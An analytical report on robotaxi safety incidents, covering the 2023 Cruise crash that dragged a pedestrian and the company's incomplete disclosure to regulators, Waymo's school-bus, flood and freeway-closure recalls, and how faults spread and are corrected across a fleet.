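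| Restrict the conditions | The fault could cause serious harm, but only in conditions the cars can reliably avoid | Enough successful encounters with those conditions, in simulation and under supervision |
| Suspend a city | The cause is local, or the cars are obstructing emergency services | Engineers have fixed the cause, and police and fire crews can move or redirect the cars |
| Put a human back | Only driving on real roads can test the correction | Simulations of the takeovers show that the human no longer prevents crashes or violations |
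| Stop and recall the whole fleet | The fault could cause serious harm anywhere, or the company does not understand it | The cause, the correction and the expected rate of recurrence, checked by someone outside the team |

The choice of response should depend on the worst harm that could plausibly have followed, as well as on what happened. If a car passes a school bus while no child is in the road, the company has been lucky, and the same failure could injure a child another time.

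A recall in the United States is a legal step in which the company files a description of the defect and its remedy with NHTSA. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so they can install new software themselves, often before they file. A recall does not in itself take any car off the road, so Waymo's recall of 3,800 robotaxis does not necessarily mean they stopped driving.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

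Cruise lost its driverless service after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities.

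| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, with the Cruise car alongside at about 18 mph |
| 0.8 before | She landed in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise software began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software recorded a side impact |
| 0.2 after | The left front wheel ran over her |
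| 1.8 after | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over |
| 5.8 after | The software detected a fault in the wheels' rotation and ordered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and that the Cruise car might have done so even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time. It covered about 24 metres in the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. If it had started braking at 7 metres per second squared one second after the first impact, it would have stopped within about 13 metres. Exponent had much fuller data, but it also named the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

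The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car was hit. The lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and set the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a mislabelled lane edge in the map made the software look for another place to stop.

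A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent noted that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

### What Cruise told the authorities

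At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. Company leaders discussed it at 6:00 and 6:45. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV later that morning.

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in any of those three meetings, and nobody asked about it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff meant to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it. The DMV maintains that Cruise played only part of the video, and a forensic review could not determine which version Cruise had used. That afternoon, city transport, police and fire officials watched the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging.

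Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with the press. The first news reports had left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders were determined to correct them. Well into the afternoon of 3 October, the company was showing journalists a video that left out the dragging. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing those reports.

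The law firm, working for Cruise and General Motors, found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. It relied mainly on employees' recollections and company documents. A year later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion.

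### The end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after learning about the dragging from another agency. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and in early November it recalled the software in all 950 of them.

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the same fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of seeing at least one such collision in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%, so more test driving would probably not have revealed the fault in time. A hazard analysis could have revealed it if the analysis had covered what the car would do with a person underneath it.

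Cruise said that with its new software, the car would have remained stationary after the 2 October crash. A correction has to pass a replay of the original crash, but the developer should also test it with changes to the person's position, the point of impact and what the sensors can see.

Cruise never returned to driverless operation. It resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). It paid a $1.5 million penalty under an agreement with NHTSA over its crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money it would take. So we can't attribute the closure to the crash alone, though losing the permits had made the business much harder to continue.

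Several claims that a safety case for these cars would need turned out to be false.

| Claim | Why it was false |
|---|---|
| The ADS anticipates hazards in the next lane | It did not foresee that the Nissan might throw the woman into its path |
| After a collision, the ADS knows where the impact was | It took a frontal impact for a side impact |
| The car pulls over only when moving is safer than staying | It did not detect a person underneath |
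| The map shows where the car may stop | The outermost lane's edge had the wrong label |
| Information from the scene reaches the people in charge | A contractor had photographed the trail of blood, but his evidence did not reach Cruise's leaders in time, and nobody interviewed the remote assistants until the following week |
| The company tells regulators the important facts | Its staff waited for questions |

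Engineers developed a correction for the false claims about the collision response within a month. The organisational claims were harder to fix, because a regulator who has received one incomplete account has reason to doubt the next.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for a school bus but could then drive on before the bus had switched off its red lights or retracted its stop arm, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo also reported that it had designed its automated driving system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. This design may have contributed to the violations.

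Waymo installed new software across its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025) and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses, including one while a student was still in the road. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics) reports that five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. At least three happened after the installation was complete. The NTSB is investigating another illegal pass from 12 January 2026.

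The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were boarding or leaving buses. Topka asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district's police chief said Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

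Once the violations continued after the update, the district had a better case for the restriction than Waymo had for refusing it. The argument for refusing is that, going by Waymo's Austin benchmark and its overall record, we would expect about 0.26 more injury crashes if people drove 100,000 miles in place of its cars. But the restriction would have lasted only a few hours on school days, and it would have protected children from a danger that Waymo had already tried and failed to remove.

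NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked. It opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, because most of the known violations came after the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The first correction did not solve the problem. It may still have made violations less frequent, since Waymo's fleet was growing and people had started looking for violations, both of which would raise the number recorded. The absence of citations since March is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many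 they passed. If they had met 3,000 and passed none, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. So many cars requested it at once that some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, then said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

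Each request was a precaution, and a test with one car and one dark signal would probably have gone well. The number of requests caused the problem. In a hypothetical example, 35 remote assistants each handle one request a minute, and 60 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by 25 a minute, so after 20 minutes 500 cars are waiting, and the last will wait about another 14 minutes.

A developer therefore has to test the whole service, with simulated requests from hundreds of cars and the real number of staff. It also needs a rule for when to stop sending out cars. Waymo's update seems sensible because it reduces the number of requests cars make, but only another large power cut would fully test it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions further traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks, though crowds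 are a different problem from traffic lights without power.

### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down but still drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps across the fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), and recalled 3,791 vehicles. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo was right to restrict the conditions its cars could drive in first, and to suspend service in whole areas when that wasn't enough.

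Waymo handled freeway construction zones less successfully. Before the June recall, its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo made corrections before returning to freeways in July, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a single closure near Burlingame, and California's ban followed.

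The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. It filed a second recall the same day because of a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished installing the correction for the second recall on 6 November.

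To lift the freeway ban, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has put specialists back behind the wheel for freeway testing. By the same reasoning as for stopped buses, it would need 3,000 closures without an error to claim that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could send test cars to planned roadworks to reach that number sooner, and use simulation to vary the cones, signs and lighting. Engineers would first have to check the simulated closures against real ones.

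### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) reports that she had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a significantly higher speed.

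That may well be true of the last second or two. But like Waymo's crash reconstructions, this comparison does not test whether the car should have been going more slowly to begin with. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit her. Assuming constant braking from the same point, it would have stopped just short of her if it had started at about 16 mph. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might have been going even more slowly.

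NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating. Their findings on the car's speed before the child appeared will matter more than their findings on its reactions, which seem to have been very good.

### Waymo's defence of its record

In December 2025 Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that high standards include "recognizing when our behavior should be better", and the company pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the school-bus incidents. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the first of them an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. After the freeway ban, Waymo called those episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

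The freeway incidents are hard to call isolated, since at least 13 occurred before the first correction and more followed it. Waymo has a stronger argument in its crash record, which outside analyses broadly support. That record is a good reason not to shut down the whole service over a freeway fault, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault uncorrected or continuing to drive where it appears.

Mawakana also said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety. Cruise's experience supports at least her point about transparency. The woman its car dragged survived, but the company still lost its permits, largely because it had failed to disclose information.

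### Faults that appear as a fleet grows

Every car in a fleet may share the same fault. If each car had an independent 1% chance of entering a particular closure, the chance of three given cars all entering it would be one in a million. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure near Burlingame because they were running similar software and met the same cones. For the same reason, Zoox's recall after the fire-scene incident had to cover its whole fleet.

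Shared software also makes faults easier to correct. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, after a collision in March 2023 the company installed an update on every affected car that improved how the software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles. No company could retrain thousands of human drivers so quickly. But a faulty update can spread just as fast, and releasing it to a few cars first helps only if the fault appears during the trial.

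Rare faults often take longer than that. Cruise expected its collision fault to recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would encounter such a fault every two and a half to 25 weeks. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would take between two and three years to cover even 10 million miles.

Incidents can also increase while the cars improve. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars. If a fleet triples its mileage and halves its violations per mile, the public still sees 50% more violations.

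The newspaper also reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, too soon for a crash rate to be meaningful. Tesla's fleet has grown quickly since June, so the company should expect faults that never appeared in the smaller fleet, and it needs to decide now which of them would make it stop.
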